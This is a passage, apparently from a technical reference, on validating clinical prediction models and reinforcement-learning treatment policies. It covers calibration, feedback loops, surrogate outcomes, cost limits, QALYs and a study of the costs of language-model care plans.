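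Keogh and van Geloven correct this by dropping patients once they depart from the strategy and giving more weight to similar patients who stay on it, as a target trial emulation does. In the example, the sickest patients had a 20% chance of going without a transplant, so each one who did counts as five (1 ÷ 0.2). The others had an 80% chance, so each one who went without counts as 1.25. The weighted number of deaths is 12 × 5 + 16 × 1.25, or 80 out of 200, which matches the predicted 40%.

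The analyst can then calculate a weighted Kaplan–Meier estimate and use it in the observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration curve. The validation data must include every important reason for treatment, even those the model does not use.

Keogh and van Geloven tested the method on simulated patients, for whom they knew the right answer. It gave correct results when its assumptions held. When they broke the assumptions, the estimates were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons the bias was smaller than when they checked only the patients who followed the strategy.

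They also applied it to 43,190 people who joined the American liver transplant waiting list between 2014 and 2019. The outcome was death or removal from the list because of worsening health. They developed models on 70% of the data and validated them on the rest.

| Result at three years | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.983 | 1.060 |
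| AUC | 0.781 | 0.552 |

The transplant model had the opposite problem from the older version of PREDICT. Its average prediction was close to correct, but it ranked patients little better than chance. A surgeon could use it to tell patients roughly how transplant recipients fare, but not to identify which patients would do best with a transplant.

A model also has to predict the difference between treatments accurately, and small errors matter more for that difference than for each risk alone. The ratios in the table imply observed risks of about 53.2% and 12.4%, so the predictions overstated the benefit of a transplant by about 1.6 points. That error hardly matters when the benefit is about 41 points, but if two cancer drugs differed by five points, it would be almost a third of the difference.

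A randomised trial is the most direct check. Researchers can group its patients by the benefit the model predicts and compare survival between the trial's arms within each group. If the model predicts that survival in one group will be ten percentage points higher on drug A than on drug B, and 68% of that group survive on A and 63% on B, the model has overstated the gain by five points. The comparison requires many patients. With 200 on each drug, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 14 points, so the trial could not rule out the predicted ten-point gain.

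### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can predict outcomes well and still harm patients once doctors use it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis. Fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

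For example, suppose 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 25 without it. The model correctly predicts survival rates of 60% and 40% from the hospital's past records. Once the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumours, 15 more patients die. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

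A calibration check would reveal a change here, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 25% now survive. But calibration can also change because a model helped patients. If doctors use it to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, fewer will die than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on past records and stays calibrated after doctors start to use it, then either it did not change anyone's treatment or the changes had no effect on the outcome. Their proof covers a simple case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and patients differ in only one yes-or-no characteristic.

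*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example of how the problem can sustain itself. Suppose a rule denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the rule excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. The technology might improve enough to save them, but the hospital would not find out because it no longer uses ECMO on such patients.

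A model that predicts survival under each treatment is less vulnerable to changes in hospital policy. For fast-growing tumours, it would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 25% without, and both figures could stay correct after the policy changed. Comparing them would also have shown that radiotherapy helped these patients. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (*AI as an intervention*, 2025) recommend that developers estimate how using a model would change patients' outcomes, for example by off-policy evaluation, before they begin an expensive trial.

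### Weighing survival against toxicity

Suppose a system predicts that a patient has a 62% chance of surviving two years on drug A and a 30% chance of severe toxicity. On drug B, the chances are 57% and 12%. To combine them into a score, the designers decide how much a percentage point of toxicity counts relative to a point of survival:

score = survival − weight × toxicity

With a weight of a quarter, drug A scores 62 − 7.5, or 54.5, and drug B scores 57 − 3, or 54.0, so the system recommends A. If it overstated survival on A by three points, A's correct score is 51.5 and B is the better choice. Correcting any overstatement of more than half a point would reverse the recommendation, and even PREDICT's better versions have larger errors than that in some groups of patients.

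The weight matters as much as the predictions.

| Weight of a toxicity point | Drug A | Drug A, if survival is overstated by 3 points | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| 0.25 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 54.0 |
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 51.0 |

A patient who most wants to see a grandchild start school may accept a lot of toxicity and choose drug A even if its predicted survival is three points too high. A pianist who fears permanent nerve damage in the hands may prefer drug B regardless of that error. Data cannot show which of them is right. If designers fix the weight of survival against side effects in the system's reward function, they make this choice for every patient, often without the patient or the doctor knowing. The system could instead show the predicted survival and side effects of both drugs and let the patient choose, or first ask how the patient weighs them.

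Some methods avoid combining outcomes into a single score. In *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (2012), clinicians state how large a difference in each outcome would justify changing treatment. The method recommends a single treatment only if it is meaningfully better on at least one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other. For example, if the thresholds are five points for survival and ten for toxicity, and drug A is better than drug B by at least five points on survival but worse by at least ten on toxicity, the method would offer both drugs. *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (Duke, Laber and colleagues, 2024) covers outcomes that experts can rank by priority but cannot sensibly combine into one number.

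Even perfectly calibrated predictions of survival and toxicity may not be enough, because they don't show how often the two occur together. Suppose a patient wants to know the chance of surviving two years without severe toxicity. On drug A, this could be anywhere from 32%, if all the toxicity occurs in survivors, to 62%, if it all occurs in patients who die. On drug B, it lies between 45% and 57%, so either drug could be better. To answer the question, a system has to predict the two outcomes jointly, for example by estimating the chance of each of the four combinations of survival and toxicity.

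Death also makes toxicity harder to measure, because a patient who dies early cannot have a side effect later. Suppose 40 of 100 patients die in the first year without severe toxicity, and 15 of the other 60 develop it in the second year, so the two-year risk is 15%. An analyst who treats the deaths as incomplete follow-up and uses the Kaplan–Meier method will get 15 out of 60, or 25%, and will wrongly conclude that a model predicting 15% is too optimistic. Analysts have to treat death as a competing event, meaning one that prevents the outcome of interest.

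Hospital records may also miss side effects that patients deal with at home. If 30% of patients have severe toxicity but the records show it for only 20%, a model trained and tested on those records can predict 20% and appear perfectly calibrated. A drug can also seem both more effective and less toxic than it is if fitter patients are more likely to receive it and the records don't include their fitness.

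### Why the best estimate is usually too high

Suppose a system compares ten treatment sequences that would each give a patient a 50% chance of survival. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 56%. The system recommends the sequence with that estimate and reports the estimate to the patient, although the true chance is 50%.

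This effect also raises the score of the best policy in a simulator, but here it affects the number a patient hears. With two sequences, the highest estimate averages about 52%, and with 100 it averages about 60%. Calibration across all estimates does not prevent this overestimation, because the low estimates that balance the high ones belong to treatments the system does not recommend. Validators therefore need to check calibration specifically for recommended treatments.

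Besides estimating survival on separate patients, developers can shrink each estimate towards the average, and shrink it more when more of the variation between estimates is likely to be error. If true survival varied between sequences with a standard deviation of two points, and the estimates had a standard error of four points, only a fifth of the variance in the estimates would be real (2² ÷ (2² + 4²)). An estimate six points above the average should then shrink to about one point above it.

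In Q-learning, the bias can build up as the program works backwards. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one model to choose the treatment and another to estimate its value. Standard confidence intervals can also be unreliable when two second-stage treatments are almost equally good for many patients. *Statistical Inference in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2010) develops an interval for these cases.

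### How DeepEN turned a score into mortality

Reinforcement-learning systems often produce a score that patients can't easily interpret, so researchers convert it into a probability. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for a system that recommends tube feeding in intensive care, using the records of 11,378 patients from one American hospital. Every four hours, the system chooses a combination of calories, protein and water. It gains 15 points if the patient survives and loses 15 if the patient dies, with smaller rewards for keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium near their target ranges.

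DeepEN scored 9.48 on a doubly robust estimate, compared with 8.11 for clinicians. To convert these scores into mortality rates, Tan and colleagues grouped clinician-treated patients by predicted score and calculated each group's mortality, which fell as the score rose. From this relationship, they estimated a mortality of 18.8% for DeepEN, compared with 22.8% for clinicians, or about 40 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

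Tan and colleagues checked the curve by comparing its mortality estimate for clinicians' treatment with the 22.5% mortality in their test data. The two are close, but this tests the curve only for the patients and treatments used to build it. Among those patients, a high score may mainly identify people who were less ill to begin with. Changing a patient's feeding can raise the score without giving them the prognosis of a less ill patient.

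Tan and colleagues scaled the rewards for blood measurements to total three points over a typical stay, about a fifth of the survival reward. DeepEN's advantage was 1.37 points, so in principle it could come entirely from better blood measurements, with no fewer deaths. Repeating the off-policy evaluation with death as the only outcome would estimate mortality more directly, without the curve.

The confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty as well. A policy based on feeding guidelines scored 7.52 ± 0.65, which the curve converted to a mortality of 25.2% ± 1.4 percentage points. Between that score and the clinicians' score, mortality on the curve changes by about four percentage points for each point of score, so the uncertainty in mortality should be about 2.6 percentage points.

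The 18.8% mortality estimate is also the lowest of six. Tan and colleagues varied the weight of the blood measurements in the reward, and estimated mortality ranged from 18.8% to 22.1%. The version that rewarded survival alone produced the 22.1% estimate, only 0.7 points better than clinicians. Given the reported margins of error, picking the lowest of six estimates that differed only by chance would probably explain less than one point of the 3.3-point range. The larger problem is that the estimated benefit depends so much on the choice of reward, as it did when Rhee changed the reward in the stroke study.

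### Prediction intervals and near-equal treatments

A confidence interval for a policy's average outcome measures uncertainty about that average, not how much outcomes vary between patients. Average survival on a sequence might be 14 months, with a confidence interval from 12 to 16, while some patients die within three months and others live for years. A prediction interval gives the range in which a new patient's outcome will probably fall. A tolerance interval covers the outcomes of at least a stated share of patients, such as 90%, with a stated level of confidence.

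Lizotte and Tahmasebi (2017), in *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, point out that these intervals are hard to construct for a learned policy because the data usually come from patients who were treated differently. The interval has to describe patients who follow the policy, and the data may include few of them.

Conformal prediction is a popular way to build such intervals. Suppose a model predicts that a new patient will live 14 months. The developers apply the model to 100 patients they held back from training and find that its error is nine months or less for 90 of them, so they give the new patient an interval of 5 to 23 months. About 90% of such intervals will contain the true survival time if new patients resemble those 100. But that 90% is an average across all patients, so the intervals could contain the true survival time for 98% of patients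 with slow-growing tumours and only 70% of those with fast-growing ones.

Predicted treatment effects are harder to calibrate because nobody can measure the model's error for an individual patient. *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework* (Bose and Dempsey, 2025) extends conformal methods to effects that change over several decisions. *SAFER* (Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to filter out uncertain treatment recommendations for sepsis. It assumes that the best treatment is ambiguous for patients who died, but patients who survived may not have received the best treatment either.

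When two treatments are almost equally good, a system can offer both. Yazzourh and Moodie (2026), in *Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, modify Q-learning to do this. A treatment a stays on the list for a patient with history h if its predicted value is close enough to the best one:

Q(h, a) ≥ best Q − ε × |best Q|

Here ε sets the tolerance. With ε at 1%, the cutoff would be 53.96, which is 1% below drug A's score of 54.5, so drugs A and B would both stay on the list. The patient and doctor could then choose between them on other grounds, such as cost, convenience or fear of a particular side effect.

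A percentage tolerance depends on where the scale starts. If the designers subtracted 50 points from every score, A would drop from 54.5 to 4.5 and B from 54.0 to 4.0. The gap would be the same, but a 1% tolerance would now exclude B. A fixed tolerance, such as one point of survival, avoids this, and Yazzourh and Moodie use one in their single-decision example. Most of the wrong recommendations in that example were for patients who would do about equally well on either treatment, and the tolerance band contained most of these errors.

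Yazzourh and Moodie also tested the method on simulated cancer patients whose dose could change every month for six months. They trained policies on 500 patients and tested them on 5,000. The near-equal policies controlled tumour size and toxicity almost exactly as well as the best policy, and all of them did better than any constant dose. This held even with ε at 0.9, which suggests that the simulation was too simple to show what happens when the tolerance is too loose. They acknowledge that it described patients by only two measurements and produced unusually regular results.

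For long sequences, the method does not list every near-equal option. With 11 possible doses at each of six decisions, there are almost 1.8 million sequences, so Yazzourh and Moodie apply the tolerance only once in the calculation. Allowing a loss of one point of survival at every decision could also lower survival by six points in total.

The tolerance should also reflect how uncertain the predictions are. If the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of four points, the error in the difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of almost six. A tolerance of one point would exclude many treatments that could easily be better than the recommended one. Yazzourh and Moodie suggest basing the tolerance, ε, on estimation error or on the smallest clinically important difference, but their method does not yet calculate the uncertainty of the list.

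## Choosing the goal: survival, surrogate outcomes and cost limits

Designers of a reinforcement-learning system set its goal by choosing the reward, and training favours whatever raises it. The methods described so far can show that a policy is likely to raise the reward, but not that the reward is the right one. A policy can delay tumour growth or free hospital beds without helping patients live longer or feel better.

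### What survival and length of stay leave out

Survival matters to almost everyone, and hospitals usually record deaths in their wards reliably. But a reward for survival at 90 days gives the same score to a patient who has gone back to work and one who is still on a ventilator. It also counts someone who dies on day 91 as a success. It leaves out pain, breathlessness and the ability to live at home. If a woman with advanced lung cancer declines more chemotherapy so that she can spend her last weeks with her family, a survival reward scores her decision as a failure.

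Survival also gives a learning program very little information. Clinicians may make 18 treatment decisions for a patient with sepsis in three days, but the program receives only one result, weeks later. Designers therefore often use a surrogate outcome, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Blood pressure, tumour size and markers of inflammation are common choices because they change quickly and researchers can measure them repeatedly.

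Length of stay is another popular goal, since beds are scarce and most patients want to go home. Zhao warns that this goal can reward premature discharge. Suppose a policy sends patients home after five days instead of seven, and one in ten comes back for another six days. The first stay is two days shorter, but average total time in hospital falls by only 1.4 days, and the patients who came back may have been harmed. Death also shortens a stay, so a patient who dies on day two would score better than one who recovers by day ten.

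Researchers can avoid both problems by counting the days a patient spends alive and out of hospital in the first 90. The patient who recovers and goes home on day ten scores 80, the one who dies on day two scores zero, and a readmission lowers the score. The score still doesn't measure how the patient feels at home.

### The CAST trial

The classic example of a misleading surrogate comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with more of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Patients entered the main comparison only if a drug had suppressed their extra beats in a preliminary phase. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

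Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The extra beats predicted death, but the drugs had other effects on the heart that outweighed any benefit from suppressing them.

A surrogate can therefore predict an outcome well and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test, which requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If it does, then among patients with the same surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received would not improve a prediction of how they fared.

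A system rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have learned to prescribe these drugs. Off-policy evaluation with the same reward would have given the policy a high score, even if the analysts had handled the weights carefully. If the records include deaths, researchers can repeat the evaluation with survival as the reward. This could reveal a large harm, although confounding could still hide it.

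### Progression-free survival in lung cancer

Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. Cancer researchers like it because they can measure it sooner than survival. Prasad and colleagues (2015) reviewed 65 published correlations between surrogate outcomes and survival in cancer trials and found that just over half were low.

Two trials in EGFR-mutated lung cancer show how much the relationship between progression-free survival and overall survival can vary. In IPASS, the targeted drug gefitinib roughly halved the rate of progression or death compared with chemotherapy among patients with these mutations (hazard ratio 0.48). Overall survival was the same in both groups, probably because most patients who started on chemotherapy later received a targeted drug. In FLAURA, the newer drug osimertinib raised median progression-free survival from 10.2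 to 18.9 months and median overall survival from 31.8 to 38.6 months.

The goal of the EGFR treatment system described at the start of this reference is progression-free survival. Bozcuk and colleagues chose it because many of the records did not document deaths, and they acknowledge that overall survival would be a more comprehensive measure. They also had no data on side effects, so the reward could not include them. Afatinib, the most common of the newer drugs in their data, often causes diarrhoea and rashes. Only 10 of the 318 patients started on osimertinib, the drug that FLAURA tested, so the system's preference for newer drugs rests on little evidence about it.

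The reward depends only on whether the patient goes a year without progression, apart from an adjustment that favours the newer drugs. Progression after two months counts the same as progression after eleven, and thirteen months of control counts the same as four years. Bozcuk and colleagues put the system online as an experimental tool for oncologists, who would need to know how the reward works to interpret the system's advice.

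Time to progression on the first drug is an especially incomplete goal for a treatment sequence. Suppose a newer drug controls a cancer for 19 months and chemotherapy then controls it for 5, for a total of 24 months. Starting with an older drug might give 10 months, followed by 10 on the newer drug and 5 on chemotherapy, for a total of 25. A reward based on time to first progression would favour starting with the newer drug by nine months, even though starting with the older drug controls the cancer for one month longer overall.

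### When more treatment always scores higher

A reward that includes benefits but not burdens tends to favour more treatment. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (Li, Liu and Kang, 2026) studied patients with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the large bowel, who were taking traditional Chinese herbal medicine to stay in remission. At each of 4,141 scheduled visits, the system could recommend reduced, standard or intensified treatment. The reward measured whether the patient's remission status had improved by the next visit.

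Li and colleagues used a regression model to predict the reward for each option, then estimated the average reward under six policies.

| Policy | Estimated reward |
|---|---|
| Always intensified | 0.864 |
| Learned policy that takes burden into account | 0.552 |
| Clinicians' actual choices | 0.063 |
| Random choice | 0.061 |
| Always standard | −0.002 |
| Always reduced | −0.669 |

Giving everyone the most intensive treatment had the highest score. But intensive treatment means more medicines, higher costs and, for some herbs, extra safety monitoring. Li and colleagues therefore trained their policy to maximise a net benefit:

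net benefit = predicted reward − κ × treatment burden × how inactive the disease is

The penalty is largest when a patient with inactive disease receives intensive treatment, and κ sets its overall size. Since the learned policy picks the option with the highest net benefit for each patient, always intensifying can't achieve a higher net benefit. This result follows from the definition, so it is not evidence that the balance is right.

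The scores in the table don't subtract the penalty. The learned policy's estimated reward is 0.312 lower than that of always intensifying, so the burden it avoided must have carried a penalty of at least 0.312. Li and colleagues don't report the value of κ or show how the policy changes with it. They also didn't derive the penalty from patients' views about taking more medicine.

Even with the penalty, the policy recommended intensified treatment for 47% of patients in the lowest third for calprotectin, a marker of bowel inflammation, and for 89% of those in the highest third. The clinicians scored almost the same as random choice, which suggests that the regression may have missed their reasons for choosing each treatment. The reward also creates a risk of reward-embedded confounding, because patients whose disease has flared up have more room to improve.

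### The mathematics of a cost limit

Designers can include cost by subtracting it from the reward or by setting a limit. With a limit, the problem is to find the policy π that gives the longest average survival S while keeping the average cost C within a budget B:

maximise E[S(π)] subject to E[C(π)] ≤ B

This is called constrained optimisation. A standard method turns the limit into a price by introducing a multiplier, λ:

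L(π, λ) = E[S(π)] − λ × (E[C(π)] − B)

The program picks a value of λ and finds the policy with the highest L. If that policy costs more than B, the program raises λ to penalize spending more heavily. If it costs less, the program lowers λ. When the policy that would be best ignoring cost is within the budget, λ falls to zero and cost has no influence.

At the solution, λ is the extra survival that one more pound would buy. If λ is 0.00005 years per pound, an extra year costs £20,000 (1 ÷ 0.00005). Any cost limit that affects the policy therefore puts a price on survival, whether or not the designers intended it. Le, Voloshin and Yue introduced fitted Q-evaluation as part of a method of this kind, which has to estimate both the cost and the benefit of each candidate policy.

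A limit on average cost allows large differences between patients. If 99 patients cost £20,000 each and one costs £2 million, the average is £39,800, which is within a limit of £40,000. A health service might accept such differences in spending. But Zhao points out that a limit on the average may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, as it would be if the limit applied to dangerous overdoses.

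### How a spending cap can choose the worse treatment

Consider two hypothetical treatments for the same patient.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 year | 3 years |
| Cost per year | £30,000 | £20,000 |
| Total cost | £30,000 | £60,000 |

A cap of £40,000 per patient rules out option 2, so the system recommends option 1. Option 2 would give the patient two more years of life for an extra £30,000, or £15,000 per extra year. It also costs less per year of life than option 1.

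The cap has this effect because spending on a patient's care ends when the patient dies. If a free drug let a patient on option 1 live for a second year, that year of care would cost another £30,000. The total would then be £60,000, and the system would have to withhold the drug to stay under the cap.

Changing what the cap applies to changes the answer. With a limit of £25,000 per year of life, option 2 is acceptable and option 1 is not. If the £40,000 limit applies to the average across many identical patients, the solution is to give option 2 to a third of them. The average cost is then exactly £40,000 and average survival is 1.67 years. The multiplier prices a year at £15,000, and at that price the two options tie:

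Option 1: 1 − 30,000 ÷ 15,000 = −1

Option 2: 3 − 60,000 ÷ 15,000 = −1

Because the options tie, the mathematics doesn't determine which patients should be in the third that receives option 2. With identical patients, choosing them would require a lottery or some rule from outside the calculation.

A hospital manager might still have good reason to worry about affording option 2, even though it is good value. If 100 new patients start treatment each year, option 1 costs £3 million a year. Option 2 costs £2 million in the first year, £4 million in the second and £6 million from the third year on, because 300 patients are then alive and receiving care. A manager who knows that the extra £3 million a year buys 200 years of life can ask for a larger budget or cut something less valuable, whereas a cap inside the reward function makes the choice without anyone seeing it.

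### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists usually compare treatments by the cost of each additional quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as less, with death at 0. These values often come from surveys. If people say that ten years with a condition are as good as eight in full health, a year with that condition counts as 0.8 QALYs.

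Suppose patients on option 1 have a weight of 0.8, while those on option 2 have more side effects and a weight of 0.6. Option 1 then provides 0.8 QALYs and option 2 provides 1.8. The extra cost of each extra QALY is:

(60,000 − 30,000) ÷ (1.8 − 0.8) = £30,000

A health service willing to pay £35,000 per QALY would choose option 2, but one willing to pay only £20,000 would not. This rule compares the total cost with the health gained. Unlike a cap, it doesn't rule out a treatment just because patients live long enough to need more of it.

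Analysts can express the same comparison as net monetary benefit, which is the value of the QALYs minus the cost. At £35,000 per QALY, option 1 has a net benefit of 0.8 × 35,000 − 30,000, or −£2,000, and option 2 has a net benefit of 1.8 × 35,000 − 60,000, or £3,000. This calculation has the same form as the multiplier method, except that the health service sets the price per QALY explicitly instead of deriving it from a budget.

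The most serious objection to QALYs is that they assign less value to extending the life of a person with a disability. Suppose a treatment would give two people ten more years of life each. The first would live those years in full health, while the second has a permanent disability, so each year counts as 0.7 QALYs. The treatment is worth 10 QALYs for the first person and 7 for the second. At £20,000 per QALY, the health service would pay up to £200,000 to treat the first person but only £140,000 to treat the second. Partly because of this concern, American law has since 2010 barred Medicare from using this kind of cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

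Some analysts respond by giving every added year of life the same value, whatever the person's disability. That removes the difference between the two people, but it also gives a drug that extends life in good health no more credit for the added years than one that extends life in constant pain.

Critics also question whose opinions set the weights. People who have a condition often rate it as less severe than members of the public who imagine living with it. QALY totals don't reflect how benefits are distributed, so a tenth of a QALY for each of 30 people counts the same as three QALYs for one person who would otherwise die. Many people would give priority to the person in danger. Supporters of QALYs reply that health services have to compare cancer drugs with hip replacements somehow, and that explicit weights are easier to examine and change than a committee's unstated judgements.

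Average weights from surveys can be wrong for an individual patient, who may balance survival against toxicity very differently. A system that maximises QALYs for a population therefore won't necessarily recommend what suits that patient.

### Valuing whole pathways

Cost-effectiveness studies usually examine one decision at a time. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, appraises drugs this way. In *Developing a Novel Model Structure for Evaluating Treatment Sequences in Oncology Pathways*, a 2025 conference abstract from NICE, Beggs, Lokuge and colleagues point out that a series of such appraisals may not produce the best treatment sequence.

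Suppose drugs A and B cost the same, and as first treatments A provides 1.0 QALYs and B provides 0.9. An appraisal of that step alone would favour A. But if the second treatment provides 0.3 QALYs after A and 0.5 after B, starting with B is better overall, with a total of 1.4 QALYs compared with 1.3.

Beggs and colleagues built a pilot model of advanced non-small-cell lung cancer that covers several lines of treatment and groups patients by tumour type and PD-L1 level. It extends the standard partitioned survival model, which uses one curve for the share of patients alive and another for the share without progression. If 65% are alive at a year and 40% are free of progression, the other 25% are living with progressed disease. The pilot adds separate estimates of costs, QALYs and the chance of moving on for each line of treatment.

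The team built the pathway model in Excel so that drug companies, doctors and other interested parties could use it more easily. Earlier models of whole pathways either simulated individual patients or needed many extra states to track how long patients had been in each condition. At list prices, net monetary benefits ranged from −£87,335 to £14,214. The health service often negotiates confidential discounts, so the net benefits at the prices it pays may be different.

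Such a model could give an AI system a better goal than a cap or the time to first progression, but the model's estimates depend on the quality of the evidence for each step. Beggs and colleagues combined trial results, earlier appraisals and real-world data, and trials rarely show how well a drug works after every possible earlier treatment. A program that searched the model for the best sequence could also exploit the model's errors, as it could in any simulator.

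### Cost as a stand-in for need

Cost can distort a system even when nobody is trying to save money. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but trained it to predict future healthcare costs because sicker people usually cost more to treat.

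Cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, they had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

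Checking calibration on cost would not have revealed the problem, because the predictions matched the outcome the designers had chosen. Obermeyer's team found it by comparing the scores with direct measures of health. They and the manufacturer then reduced the bias by 84% with a version that predicted a combination of health and cost.

A treatment policy could repeat this mistake at every step. If its reward treats low spending as a sign of good health, it will score patients who can't get appointments as doing well. Zhao notes that such errors can reinforce themselves, because a group given fewer resources can show less benefit in the records, which can then seem to justify giving it even less.

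### What language models spend when nobody sets a limit

Language models usually write treatment plans without being told how much a test should be worth. A 2026 study in *NEJM AI* compared the cost of such plans with the cost of physicians' plans. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* describes the design. Researchers had 20 general-purpose models write plans from 200 anonymised notes from clinic and emergency visits. Separate language models then extracted the orders from both sets of plans and priced them at 2026 Medicare rates.

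The models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, 3.2 times the $97 average for the physicians' plans. Averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599. These figures cover tests and referrals (Xi, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). According to a Russian-language news report, Hi-News's *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи*, the models also recommended more drugs, but the researchers did not price them.

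Tests accounted for about half of the difference, at $176 per visit for the models and $71 for the physicians. Physicians ordered no diagnostic tests at 66.5% of the visits, and the models ordered some at 45% to 79% of those visits. Many were routine blood tests, such as blood counts and cholesterol. The researchers compared this to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

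When the researchers told the models to be careful with money, costs fell, but even the strictest instruction left them 1.4 times as high as the physicians', Hi-News reports. The physicians' plans are an imperfect standard, though. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed guidelines and included tests or other orders that the physician had left out. The physicians had also seen the patients, while the models had only the notes.

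The study therefore shows that the models recommend more care, but not how much of it is wasteful. Its dollar figures are also estimates for a single visit, not actual bills. A study of whole treatment sequences would have to track later effects, because unneeded tests can lead to false alarms and more tests, while useful ones can prevent expensive illness.

Language models showed much more restraint in another study, recommending against medically unnecessary tests and treatments in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advising against necessary ones in 0.6%, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*. They did worse where medical opinion is divided, recommending unnecessary ultrasound scans in 42.8% of cases of small thyroid nodules found by chance. Some chatbots recommended unnecessary tests less than 10% of the time and others up to 80%.

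The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A model may identify a particular test as pointless and still add several others when it writes a plan from scratch. To find out what a model will cost, a hospital has to test it on the task it will perform.

### Showing the trade-off

Designers can show what each policy achieves on two goals instead of fixing the balance between them in advance. A policy belongs on the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Doctors, patients or managers can then choose a policy on the curve.

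Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, trained systems that let the user set the balance between mortality and length of stay after training. They compared three such systems with three conventional ones on American intensive-care records, using eleven pairs of weights.

The results depended heavily on the evaluation method. With equal weights, one of the adjustable systems, Adaptive CPQL, scored 0.874 on weighted importance sampling, close to the best score of 0.883. On fitted Q-evaluation, it scored 0.255, the lowest of the six. For the system that Bansal and Sharma favoured, the estimates from weighted importance sampling were least certain for mortality, the outcome that matters most. The confidence interval was 0.621 wide when mortality was the sole goal, but only 0.015 wide when length of stay was.

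Bansal and Sharma also report a single combined score for each pair of weights. A doctor choosing between policies would need to see mortality and length of stay separately, for example "two fewer days in hospital and one more death per 200 patients".

Varying the weights can also miss reasonable options. The table shows three hypothetical treatment sequences.

| Sequence | Months of survival | Months without severe symptoms |
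|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 4 |
| B | 18 | 7 |
| C | 14 | 12 |

Sequence B is a compromise that some patients might choose, but no weighted average of the two columns ranks it first. A ranks first if survival has more than about 44% of the weight, and otherwise C does. A system that only adjusts weights would never show B to the patient, while a full list of the options would include it.

Zhao argues that researchers should treat sensitivity to the reward as a main result. If a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, they have found a problem with the goal rather than a better policy. DeepEN's estimated benefit, for instance, depended heavily on the weight its designers gave to blood measurements. Such an analysis can't establish which weights are right or reveal an outcome that the designers left out.

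### Rules that the system cannot trade away

Some treatments should be excluded whatever their predicted benefit, such as a drug that has previously caused the patient a life-threatening allergic reaction. Designers sometimes handle this with a large penalty, but Zhao warns that optimisation can still select such a treatment if its predicted benefit is high enough. If a fatal reaction carries a 500-point penalty and the system estimates its probability at 1%, the expected penalty is only 5 points, so a predicted benefit of 6 points would outweigh it.

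A hard exclusion removes the drug before the system compares the remaining options. It also avoids the overcautious dosing that a severe toxicity penalty produced in the givinostat study, because a penalty on every toxicity affects all doses, while an exclusion can apply only to clearly unacceptable ones.

But exclusions depend on accurate records. Most people whose records list a penicillin allergy turn out not to be allergic when doctors test them, so a strict rule would deny many of them the best antibiotic. An allergy missing from the records would not trigger the rule. Most side effects also fall somewhere between trivial and unacceptable, so designers still have to weigh them against benefits.

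### Learning the goal from preferences

Another approach is to infer the reward from judgements about which patients did better. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used a language model to read hospital discharge summaries and score each patient's course from 1 to 5. The scale takes account of recovery, complications and response to treatment as well as survival. The team then trained a reward function on pairs of patients so that the one with the higher score would usually receive the higher total reward, R:

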